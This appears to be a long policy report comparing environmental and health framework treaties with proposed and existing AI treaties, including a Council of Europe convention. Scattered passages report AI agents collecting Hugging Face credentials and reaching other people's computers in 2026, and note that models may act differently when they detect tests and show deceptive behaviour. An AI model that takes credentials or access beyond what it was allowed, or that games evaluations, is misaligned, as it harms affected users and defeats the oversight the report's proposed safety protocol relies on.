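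Even so, Paris may have made some difference. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. Projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* in the Vietnamese environmental magazine Tạp chí Môi trường. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, wrote in *Message to parties and observers* in 2025 that before Paris, emissions were heading for a rise of 20 to 48% by 2035, whereas the pledges he had received pointed to a fall of about 12%.

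His starting point exaggerates the agreement's effect, because the secretariat took it from scenarios with little or no climate policy. Governments would probably have done something without Paris, and solar power became more than 80% cheaper in the decade after 2010 for reasons that had little to do with any treaty. Downs and colleagues found the same difficulty in measuring depth, since it is hard to know what governments would have done without an agreement.

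### The American exit and the consensus rule

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). On 27 February 2026 it gave notice that it would also leave the parent convention, and that withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Until then it remains a party to the convention, but not to the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement.

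The second exit, from the convention itself, could be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement alone. President Biden was able to return to Paris within weeks in 2021 because the United States had never left the convention. Only parties to the convention can join Paris, so a future president would first have to rejoin the convention, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

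No other country has followed. Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) reports that André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 climate conference, said in November that none had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention. This shows some resilience, but a state has little to gain by leaving when it sets its own target.

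Since the American exit, the gap between what states have pledged and what their policies would deliver appears to have narrowed. This is mainly because the UN Environment Programme no longer counts the pledge of the United States, which was not complying with it. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

Those that stayed have trouble making decisions. The climate convention's parties have never agreed on a voting rule and still work from draft rules of procedure, so in practice they decide by consensus. At the conference in Antalya in November 2026, they failed to adopt a main political text. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked any language on fossil fuels and a larger group that rejected a text without such language. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship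 derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, blames the EU, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a move away from fossil fuels. The parties adopted several narrower decisions, but they could not agree on the agenda item about how they take decisions and postponed it to the next conference.

### Biodiversity and tobacco

The Convention on Biological Diversity, also from 1992, has led to two main protocols. The Cartagena Protocol covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, and the Nagoya Protocol covers how companies and researchers share the profits from plants and other genetic resources. Neither deals with the loss of habitat to farming and logging, one of the main causes of extinction. The parties have relied on political targets for that. They set 20 targets in 2010 for the following decade, and the world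 had fully met none of them by 2020. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, put more obligations into the parent treaty. Health warnings must cover at least 30% of a cigarette packet within three years, and parties must ban tobacco advertising within five, as far as their constitutions allow. The convention also requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry. More than 180 states have joined the convention, but fewer than half of them have joined its only protocol, which deals with smuggling. Tobacco use has declined, but in many rich countries it had been falling for decades before 2003, so the treaty's contribution is hard to isolate.

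These dates allow a comparison of how long states waited for specific rules after agreeing on general ones.

| Convention (adopted; in force) | Later treaty (adopted; in force) | Years from convention's adoption to later treaty in force | Years between the two entries into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1985; 1988) | Montreal Protocol (1987; 1989) | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Climate (1992; 1994) | Kyoto Protocol (1997; 2005) | 12.8 | 10.9 |
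| Climate (1992; 1994) | Paris Agreement (2015; 2016) | 24.5 | 22.6 |
| Biodiversity (1992; 1993) | Cartagena Protocol (2000; 2003) | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Biodiversity (1992; 1993) | Nagoya Protocol (2010; 2014) | 22.4 | 20.8 |
| Tobacco (2003; 2005) | Protocol on illicit trade (2012; 2018) | 15.3 | 13.6 |

The last column makes ozone look faster than it was, because the Vienna Convention took three and a half years to enter into force. Governments finished the protocol before the convention was binding. Measured from the convention's adoption, the ozone protocol took almost four years to enter into force, while the other first protocols took between 11 and 15. Paris and Nagoya were later additions, so their longer delays partly reflect when governments chose to negotiate them.

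### Why ozone was faster

The ozone and climate conventions have the same basic form, so the form cannot explain why the ozone convention led quickly to deep cuts and the climate convention did not. The usual explanations are differences in the cost of cuts, the availability of substitutes, the number of producers, the use of trade penalties and the ease of checking compliance.

Cost is the best-supported explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the long-run benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. These estimates are rough, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the figures were off by several times. In Barrett's model, the United States therefore had no reason to free ride. On climate, most of the studies available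 to American officials in the late 1990s found that Kyoto would cost the United States more than it would gain.

The cost of meeting limits depended largely on whether substitutes were available. Chemical companies could replace CFCs in most uses within a few years, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support international limits. Coal, oil and gas had no comparable substitutes in 1997. Emissions grew more slowly as solar and wind power became cheaper, which fits this explanation, although slower growth in heavy industry also contributed.

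The number of producers within each country also mattered. A government could end CFC production by dealing with a handful of chemical companies, whereas to end carbon dioxide emissions it has to change power stations, vehicles, heating and steelmaking, and some voters and industries oppose each change. The two problems are more alike in how few states account for most of them. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force with 11 ratifications if those parties represented two thirds of world consumption, so its negotiators must have expected a few parties to account for most of the problem. Greenhouse gas emissions are fairly concentrated too, with China, the United States, India and the EU producing more than half.

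Trade penalties explain less about why states joined the Montreal Protocol than is often thought, at least for the leading states. The United States ratified in April 1988, and Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Community followed by December, well before the first import bans were due in 1990. These big consumers had also written the penalties themselves. The penalties probably did more to bring in smaller states that traded with them, as one would expect from Barrett and Dannenberg's finding about tipping points. The fund seems at least as important as the penalties for China and India, since both refused the original protocol despite its trade penalties and joined after developed countries offered to pay.

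Ease of checking is the explanation with the weakest support. Parties to the ozone protocol report their own production, imports and exports, and scientists can compare the totals with measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down. But emissions from fossil fuels are also fairly easy to estimate from records of fuel sales. Canada's own published figures showed that it had missed its Kyoto target, and nobody could make it comply.

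HFCs are close to a test case because governments tried to control them under both regimes. Kyoto grouped them with carbon dioxide and four other gases or groups of gases, and its targets applied only to developed countries, which could meet them without cutting HFCs. In 2016, the parties to the ozone protocol adopted a timetable, in force since 2019, that will eventually cut HFC use by 80 to 85% in both developed and developing countries. A small industry makes HFCs and has substitutes to sell, so this suggests that the economics of a gas matter more than whether the danger is to ozone or the climate. But the ozone protocol also had a fund, trade limits and officials who had already overseen the phase-out of CFCs, and we can't separate their influence from that of the economics using this comparison.

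## A framework convention for AI: proposals, design choices and the problem of speed

In 2024 two groups of researchers proposed a framework convention for AI. Both worried that governments would agree on general aims and then take years to settle the details. To avoid this, one group proposed that governments negotiate a safety protocol immediately, alongside the convention, and the other proposed putting the strongest obligations in the convention itself.

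### Nine protocols, with safety first

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a short parent treaty. The treaty would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and ensure that decisions about AI's future are legitimate. It would set out principles and create a conference of the parties, but leave most other institutions to the protocols so that governments could agree on the treaty quickly.

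One proposal for a framework convention on AI outlines nine possible protocols. Three concern benefits: access to AI tools, the use of AI for public goods such as vaccines, and the sharing of income from AI. Four concern risks: public safety, concentrated power, mass persuasion and military use. The last two cover how to make decisions that affect all of humanity and how to prepare for much more advanced or even sentient AI.

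The safety protocol would come early because the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. A party could not let anyone under its control develop or use a system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety. It would have to enforce common standards on developers and companies that supply computing power, and cooperate with monitoring of its AI facilities. It would have to regulate riskier systems more strictly.

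| Risk to global public safety | Who may build the system | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone | National rules only |
| Manageable | Licensed developers | Common standards, such as outside safety evaluations and protection against theft |
| Tolerable | One joint international laboratory | The political council must authorise the work |
| Unacceptable | Nobody | The ban lasts until safety and control methods are adequate |

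A political council would decide how much risk belongs in each tier, and a scientific commission would estimate the risk of particular systems. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance. The joint laboratory would build what private companies could not, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

For comparison, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear plants, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that the methods are in their infancy. They want regulators to use the most conservative estimates within a reasonable range. Experts disagree so widely about AI that this rule could put many frontier models in the top two tiers. The commission would also have to judge some systems before training, using proxies such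 as the planned amount of computing power.

The plan combines a modest parent treaty with a much more ambitious safety protocol, which could take the most advanced work away from American and Chinese companies and give it to a shared laboratory. Splitting the agreement in two postpones the dispute over that transfer but doesn't make it easier to resolve. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the cooperation required as arguably unprecedented, and would let a core group of states start before the protocol became universal.

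### Firm duties from the start

Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid, with general duties on disputed subjects and detailed ones where states already agree. The detailed duties would include bans on certain kinds of AI. An existing or new institution would begin checking compliance immediately. If governments would not accept a full system of verification, the convention could create a basic one, which the conference of the parties could develop without a further treaty.

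Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions from 2024 that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI as evidence that states agree on something. The resolutions are weak support for a ban, because governments can endorse those words without agreeing on what to forbid. One of the bans they suggest would cover highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. Such a ban has become harder to agree on since 2024, because companies now compete to sell agents that do long tasks. Governments can probably ban a type of system most easily before anyone earns money from it.

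The convention would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. This would oblige governments to negotiate but not to reach agreement, and a state that dislikes a protocol need not ratify it.

Economic incentives might do more. Parties could make access to their markets depend on meeting international standards for managing risk. They could also reserve some of AI's benefits for members, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that renounce nuclear weapons. Such benefits would appeal most to states that need foreign models and chips, and would have less effect on the United States, which would supply most of them.

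### Proposals since 2025

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) proposes that the UN General Assembly first create a platform to set standards and oversee their use. Conventions would then gradually add duties for member states. The paper comes from a Chinese-led working group with a co-leader at the University of Cambridge and contributors from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The group suggests several models, including the treaty that requires governments to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The paper sets no limits on frontier AI models and gives no dates.

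Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reverses the order of a framework convention by starting with a firm limit. NATO members and China would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would last for a fixed period. After that, an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions for raising it. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties that Finke examined specified when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty should end.

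Some drafts have a different purpose. Globethics' *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026) presents the Munich Convention, a draft treaty on AI, data and human rights to which more than 50 experts contributed.

### What the United Nations has already built

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, two things a framework convention might otherwise have to create.

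The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published their first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026. They warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists other findings, including a lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. The panel could play the role for AI that expert panels played for the ozone treaty, whose parties reviewed their limits after reading the experts' reports, but governments have no duty to act on the AI panel's reports.

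The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, most of the world's governments attended. According to a United Nations transcript, one of the chairs recalled on the second day that Secretary-General Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

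The official conclusions did not include his request. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None involves a duty on frontier developers. The legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! thought access to AI was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. Countries differed even on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on them, but Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention them.

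Governments had shown similar priorities beforehand. Across more than 1,500 written submissions, they were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). These views may have changed since the Geneva meeting, which ended three days before OpenAI's agents began collecting Hugging Face credentials and two weeks before anyone outside the company knew whose agents they were.

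The next session is in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

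### Whether the form suits AI

Villalobos and Maas feared that AI governance would split between two treaties. The United States and its allies might write one on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. China might lead countries of the Global South in writing another that put more emphasis on sharing benefits. A framework convention could keep both groups in one treaty by including general promises on both subjects and leaving the difficult parts for later.

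By late 2026 the United States was resisting any global AI treaty. On September 23 Michael Kratsios repeated the US rejection of global governance at the UN Security Council and urged each country to regulate AI for itself, according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). In February the United States was one of only two states to vote against the scientific panel, according to Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes. Vague wording helped the climate convention through the US Senate in 1992, but it does little to satisfy a government that objects to having a global institution.

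The bargain would also place the most demands on the United States, which has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15%, according to the UN panel's figures. American companies would bear most of the safety duties, and the United States would have to provide most of the benefits that others want to share. It would need something in return, perhaps limits on Chinese developers that it could verify. A later administration might value that more than the current one does.

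A better argument for a framework convention is that governments don't yet know which abilities are most dangerous or how best to test for them, so a detailed treaty could lock in early mistakes. But the UN panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason to leave the details of tests to later protocols than to have no limits in the meantime, because something irreversible could happen while governments wait. Finke's temporary cap would also give them time to learn, but if the danger turned out to be small, it would have delayed useful models.

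A single convention could also reduce fragmentation. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel counted more than 40 frameworks and guidelines for AI and found them inconsistent and rarely tested. Common definitions would help regulators compare results. But a convention with nine protocols could itself fragment, because states might join the ones on access and benefits and refuse the one on safety. Governments' stated priorities before Geneva suggest that many would want to begin with access. To prevent selective joining, the convention could open its benefit-sharing protocol only to states that had also joined the safety protocol.

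### How far AI moves while governments negotiate

Governments took two and a half years to get from the ozone convention to the Montreal Protocol. Almost eleven years passed between the climate convention's entry into force and the Kyoto Protocol's. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). At that rate, it would grow tenfold in two and a half years and about 24,000-fold in almost eleven.

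That comparison exaggerates the contrast because the Montreal figure is the time between adoptions, while the Kyoto figure is the time between entries into force. The table compares the same intervals for both.

| Period | Ozone and Montreal: years / growth | Climate and Kyoto: years / growth |
|---|---|---|
| Convention adopted to protocol adopted | 2.5 / 10 times | 5.6 / 175 times |
| Convention adopted to protocol in force | 3.8 / 33 times | 12.8 / over 130,000 times |
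| Convention in force to protocol in force | 0.3 / 1.3 times | 10.9 / 24,000 times |

The middle row matters most for safety, since a protocol does not normally bind anyone until it is in force.

Growth is unlikely to continue at this rate for a decade. Epoch AI estimates that it has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Even if chips became a hundred times more energy-efficient, 24,000 times as much computing would need 240 times as much electricity. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, computing power would grow about threefold over Montreal's two and a half years and 150-fold over Kyoto's eleven.

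Danger does not rise in proportion to computing power, because companies use much of that power to serve customers. Models can also become more dangerous without more computing power, since, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms improve them too. The figures are most useful for showing how quickly a rule could go out of date. A computing threshold that covered only a few leading developers when negotiations began might cover hundreds of companies by the time the rule took effect.

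The objection still applies without the largest numbers. In the test case the rival is six months behind, and even the Montreal negotiations took five times that long.

### Ways to save time

States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application could have avoided most of the Kyoto Protocol's seven-year wait for ratifications, but it would not have shortened the five and a half years before the protocol was adopted. A state can also end provisional application easily, normally just by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty.

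The parties could also put the technical details in annexes that they can change without ratification. The ozone treaty's adjustments work this way. Similarly, under the main treaty on ship safety, which the World Internet Conference group cites as a model, changes to most technical rules take effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An AI annex could list the abilities to test for, the approved tests and the size of model they apply to.

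Deciding who gets to vote is hard. The ozone treaty's original rule required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way, the United States would have a veto. With one vote per state, the United States and China could both be outvoted on rules for their own companies, so they would probably refuse to join. Negotiators could instead require the consent of every state that hosts a frontier developer. Any of those states could then block a stricter rule, but an agreed change would still take months instead of years.

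Governments can also agree in advance on duties that apply only if a model crosses a capability threshold, for example by breaking into a well-defended network without human help. This should appeal to governments that doubt the danger, because if they are right, the duties will never apply. Agreeing early also means diplomats do not have to start negotiating during an emergency.

A threshold has to be accurate and easy to verify, and Finke notes that these qualities tend to conflict. Computing power is fairly easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Capability tests track danger more closely, but testers can miss an ability, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, spoke in July of growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. A treaty could use computing power to determine which models a developer must test, and the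 test results to determine what the developer must do next.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Annexes and thresholds help only after governments have adopted a protocol. The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, show how hard it can be to adopt one.

They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework convention of 1980 whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Villalobos and Maas cite it as an example of one that bridged political divisions. Its parties also acted quickly on a new technology in 1995, when they adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

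The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. By the end of 2025 they still had no protocol. The group's latest mandate, which ran to the end of 2026, covered only elements of a possible instrument and left open whether that instrument would be binding.

The main procedural obstacle is the consensus rule, which lets any party block a text. Russia, India and the United States have all opposed a binding treaty at various points. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but the vote could not override the consensus rule in Geneva.

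States that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere. Governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines left the same convention's process and concluded their own treaty in 1997. Their treaty was much stricter, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. For frontier AI, a treaty without the United States and China would exclude 90% of the computing power that the UN panel counted.

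Part of the difference between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is that armies had little use for the lasers but expect a great deal from autonomy. Frontier AI is closer to autonomy, so a voting rule alone would not produce a strong protocol. It would still stop a single government from blocking everyone else. Negotiators would have to put the rule in the parent convention, before they knew which protocols it would help to pass.

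### What a first safety protocol could require

A protocol narrow enough for governments to negotiate quickly could oblige each party, in plain words, to do the following:

1. Make developers test any model above a size set in an annex for the dangerous abilities listed there. They must do this before their own staff start using the model, not just before release.
2. Make developers run those tests on computers with no route to the internet, and keep records that a regulator can inspect.
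3. Warn the other parties within 72 hours if a model breaks into outside systems or crosses a danger threshold in a test. The warning must help them repair their defences without explaining how to build the model.
4. Give a national regulator the power to halt training, internal use or release. The regulator must use it when a model crosses the threshold, until outside experts have found the safeguards adequate.
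5. Let experts from other parties observe the tests and question the regulator.
6. Meet every six months to update the annex by vote, with changes taking effect three months later.
7. Stop exports of advanced AI chips to any state that neither joins nor proves that it follows the same rules.

The third duty extends the rule for nuclear accidents to dangers that a developer discovers before any accident. The seventh combines the ozone treaty's trade limits with the incentives that Villalobos and Maas recommend. The list leaves out the CIGI plan's joint laboratory, which would take longest to negotiate.

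The most demanding duty requires parties to have the power to halt a model. Without it, the protocol would mainly be a system for testing and reporting. The European Commission can already withdraw a model from the EU market, but this duty would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The United States would probably need new legislation to comply. The fifth duty is much weaker than a right of inspection, because observers would see only the tests that the host government knew about.

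### The test case before and after a protocol

In the years between a framework convention and its protocol, governments would have a general duty to take appropriate measures against serious risks from AI. A government could meet that duty by publishing guidance. National law would still determine whether developers had to test their models.

If the company found that the model could break into power grids and hospitals, its government might have a duty to "cooperate" with other states, but no deadline for telling them. Other parties could call a meeting through the secretariat, which is more than a declaration usually offers, but they could not order a halt or send anyone to check. A state that suffered an attack could make a legal claim, but it would have trouble proving that the measures had not been appropriate. A hybrid convention might already ban such a model if its negotiators had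 foreseen this ability and described it clearly.

With the protocol in force, the developer would have to test the model on machines cut off from the internet before its staff used it. Other parties would hear of the result within three days and could spend the following months repairing their systems. The regulator would have to halt the model even if the company's board wanted to go ahead. Foreign experts could watch the tests and question the regulator but would still depend on the host government for access.

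The rival would remain outside. Its government would have no right to the warning but might learn of it anyway, since dozens of states would know. The chip restrictions would slow the rival if it relied on imports, and this time its government could end them by joining. The restrictions would have less effect on a Chinese rival, because China is already under American export controls and is building its own chips.

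The developer's government could also leave. Finke recommends a four-month notice period, partly so that members can stay ahead if an outsider starts to catch up. Under that clause, the government could give notice on the day of the failed test and let its company release the model four months later, two months before the rival was expected to catch up.

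## Binding treaties with weak duties: the Council of Europe convention

A watered-down treaty legally binds its parties but barely changes what they do, because negotiators loosened its duties or filled them with exceptions. In the terms used earlier, it is high on obligation and low on depth. Parties are seldom tempted to breach it because complying is so easy.

A framework convention can look much like a watered-down treaty on the day of signing, but its drafters intend to add the details later. A watered-down treaty has weak duties because some governments refused stronger ones, and it may offer no practical way to restore them. Earlier drafts and the rules for adding to the text help to tell the two apart. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, is both.

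### How negotiators weaken a text

The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) contains examples of most of the usual techniques. The table's examples of the other two come from the ozone and climate treaties.

| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Narrow definition | The Montreal Protocol's first list of controlled substances had only five CFCs and a few halons |
| Carve-out | "Matters relating to national defence" are outside the AI convention (Article 3) |
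| Choice of duties | A party may apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" (Article 3) |
| Open-ended standard | Parties take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability (Article 12) |
| Deference to national law | Parties apply the principles in a manner "appropriate to its domestic legal system" (Article 6) |
| Reservation, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty when it joins | A federal state may limit its duties in areas that its constituent states control (Articles 33 and 34) |
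| Weak monitoring | Parties report on themselves, to a conference that meets "whenever necessary" (Articles 23 and 24) |
| Late entry into force | The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force |
| Easy exit | A party can leave on about three months' notice (Article 35) |

Some of these clauses are useful. "Appropriate measures" allows countries with very different legal systems to join the same treaty, and few governments would sign anything that opened their armed forces to outside review. But the clauses weaken the AI convention more in combination, because each party largely decides for itself what its vague duties mean.

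The convention avoids some of the techniques. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include frontier models, and it allows no reservations except one for federal states.

### Who negotiated it

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China, India and Russia did not take part. The fullest account of the talks is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. It draws on interviews with participants and finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote.

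The European Commission was defending the AI Act, which EU legislators were still writing. The Commission slowed the talks until the member states gave it a mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began only the following spring. Many EU governments cared more about getting other countries to join the treaty than about strict wording, since the AI Act would bind them whatever the treaty required. The Biden administration wanted a treaty among democracies, but Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the administration did not want to promise more than it could deliver under existing law.

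Another 68 people from civil society, universities and industry could attend the plenary meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes their exclusion to American pressure. Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group worked faster and that earlier positions had leaked. Companies that attended, including Meta and Microsoft, said little once they saw that the treaty would not regulate them directly.

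### Companies, national security and research

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), from January of that year, was the starting point for negotiations. It covered activities throughout the life of an AI system, "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It excluded national defence, but had no general exemption for national security or research. The committee's chair had prepared the draft as a basis for talks, so its terms are not evidence of what governments had accepted.

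The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover all companies by default and let states opt out. By December 2023, the Council of Europe's draft (2023) listed three competing versions of the treaty's scope.

The final text applies fully to public bodies and their contractors. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. A party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or choose other measures, and it can change its declaration at any time. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the resulting lack of clarity could jeopardise the convention's overall aim, because private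 companies develop so much AI.

The first declarations show how little a party has to explain. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records Norway's promise to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU's promise to do so through the AI Act. Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures", which repeats the treaty's phrase without naming any measures.

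The two sides reversed roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join and then use an exemption to avoid their obligations. EU member states had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the Americans gave way.

A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Meyer, in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, calls this formula particularly elastic and notes that governments have described even steel tariffs as a security matter. The exempted activities are supposed to respect international law, which Hoxtell counts as a success for civil society. But three of the four options in the December 2023 draft were stronger. They allowed the exemption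 only "if" the activities complied with international law, and only for "essential" security interests. The final text drops the word "essential" and merely records an "understanding" that the activities comply.

Both disputes fit Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, which holds that the least willing party limits what can be agreed. The United States was less willing to have the treaty cover companies, the EU was less willing to have it cover national security, and each got most of what it wanted.

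Officials argued less about research, because most feared that regulating it would hold back innovation. The convention exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers test them in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception matters after the events of 2026, because it arguably brings tests under the convention if agents can reach other people's computers and the personal data on them. The convention would still exempt tests on a sealed machine, no matter how dangerous the model was.

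### What else changed

| Subject | January 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Parties ensure that "adequate safety, security" and robustness requirements exist | Parties promote reliability "as appropriate"; this "could include" requirements on quality and security |
| Bans | National law must make it possible to ban certain applications | Parties must "assess the need" for a ban on certain uses |
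| Human review | A right to human review of AI decisions that affect human rights | Safeguards in line with existing international and national law |
| Testing before first use | No specific duty | Required "where appropriate" |
| Sharing information | "On a regular basis", about systems that parties consider risky | "As appropriate", but expressly including risks found in research and at companies |
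| Disputes | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, if the parties agree | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
| Reports by parties | None | Within two years of joining, then periodically |

The December 2023 draft also had an article on protecting whistleblowers and another on health and possibly the environment. Neither article is in the final convention, although its preamble mentions health and the environment.

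Some provisions became stronger during the talks. Governments added the reporting duty in the last months, and the testing provision is more specific than anything in the first draft. But the most important change for frontier models weakened the safety article. The first draft obliged governments to have safety requirements for developing AI, while a government can comply with the final article by encouraging good practice.

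### Signatures and ratifications

Ministers opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. That December, Meyer expected it to enter into force early in 2025, because it needed only five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU made on 15 May 2026.

The convention cannot be in force in December 2026. Once it has enough ratifications, three months must pass, and it then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after that count, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

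Five signatories are outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Only the EU has ratified the convention, and it already had its own, much stricter law. The convention's depth for the EU is close to zero, because the EU will apply it to companies mainly through rules it adopted before ratifying.

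### Whether it is a framework convention

The convention has the usual parts of a framework convention. Its aim is that activities involving AI should be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets general duties and establishes a conference of the parties, served by the Council of Europe's secretariat. According to the preamble, "further instruments" may supplement it.

The Council of Europe convention has weak procedures for adding to its terms. No article provides for protocols, lists subjects for them or sets a date for starting work on them. The conference of the parties can discuss additions and make recommendations. An amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 member states, and then the acceptance of every party. A party from outside Europe would have no vote in that committee but, like any other party, could block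 an amendment by refusing to accept it. Adjustments under the ozone treaty, by contrast, can bind a party that voted against them.

Governments can add a protocol even though the convention has no article on protocols. The Council of Europe's conventions on human rights and data protection both have protocols. But a protocol on frontier safety would have to cover private developers by default and extend to research and security work that the parent treaty leaves out, which is far more than adding detail. The treaty's broad principles are typical of a framework convention, but its gaps on companies and security exist because some governments did not want those duties.

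### The case for the convention

The convention's defenders can reply that it was never mainly about catastrophic accidents. When governments use AI themselves, for example in courts or welfare offices, it requires independent oversight and a way for people to complain about systems that seriously affect their rights. A country with no AI law would have to create some of this, so the treaty could require substantial change there even if it requires almost none in the EU. Judges could also use it when they apply older rights to new technology.

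The broad wording may help the convention last. Hoxtell compares it with the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which is still in use because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies. By December 2024 that treaty had 76 parties, far more than the Council has members. However, China, Russia and India stayed out, and governments later negotiated a separate cybercrime treaty at the UN, partly because many of them had no say in the first one. An AI treaty without China could face the same objection.

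Chile, Brazil, Ghana and South Korea are among the countries that have shown interest in becoming observers. A state that took no part in the negotiations can join only once the convention is in force and every party agrees to invite it. Slow ratification is therefore also delaying the wider membership that the weaker wording was meant to attract.

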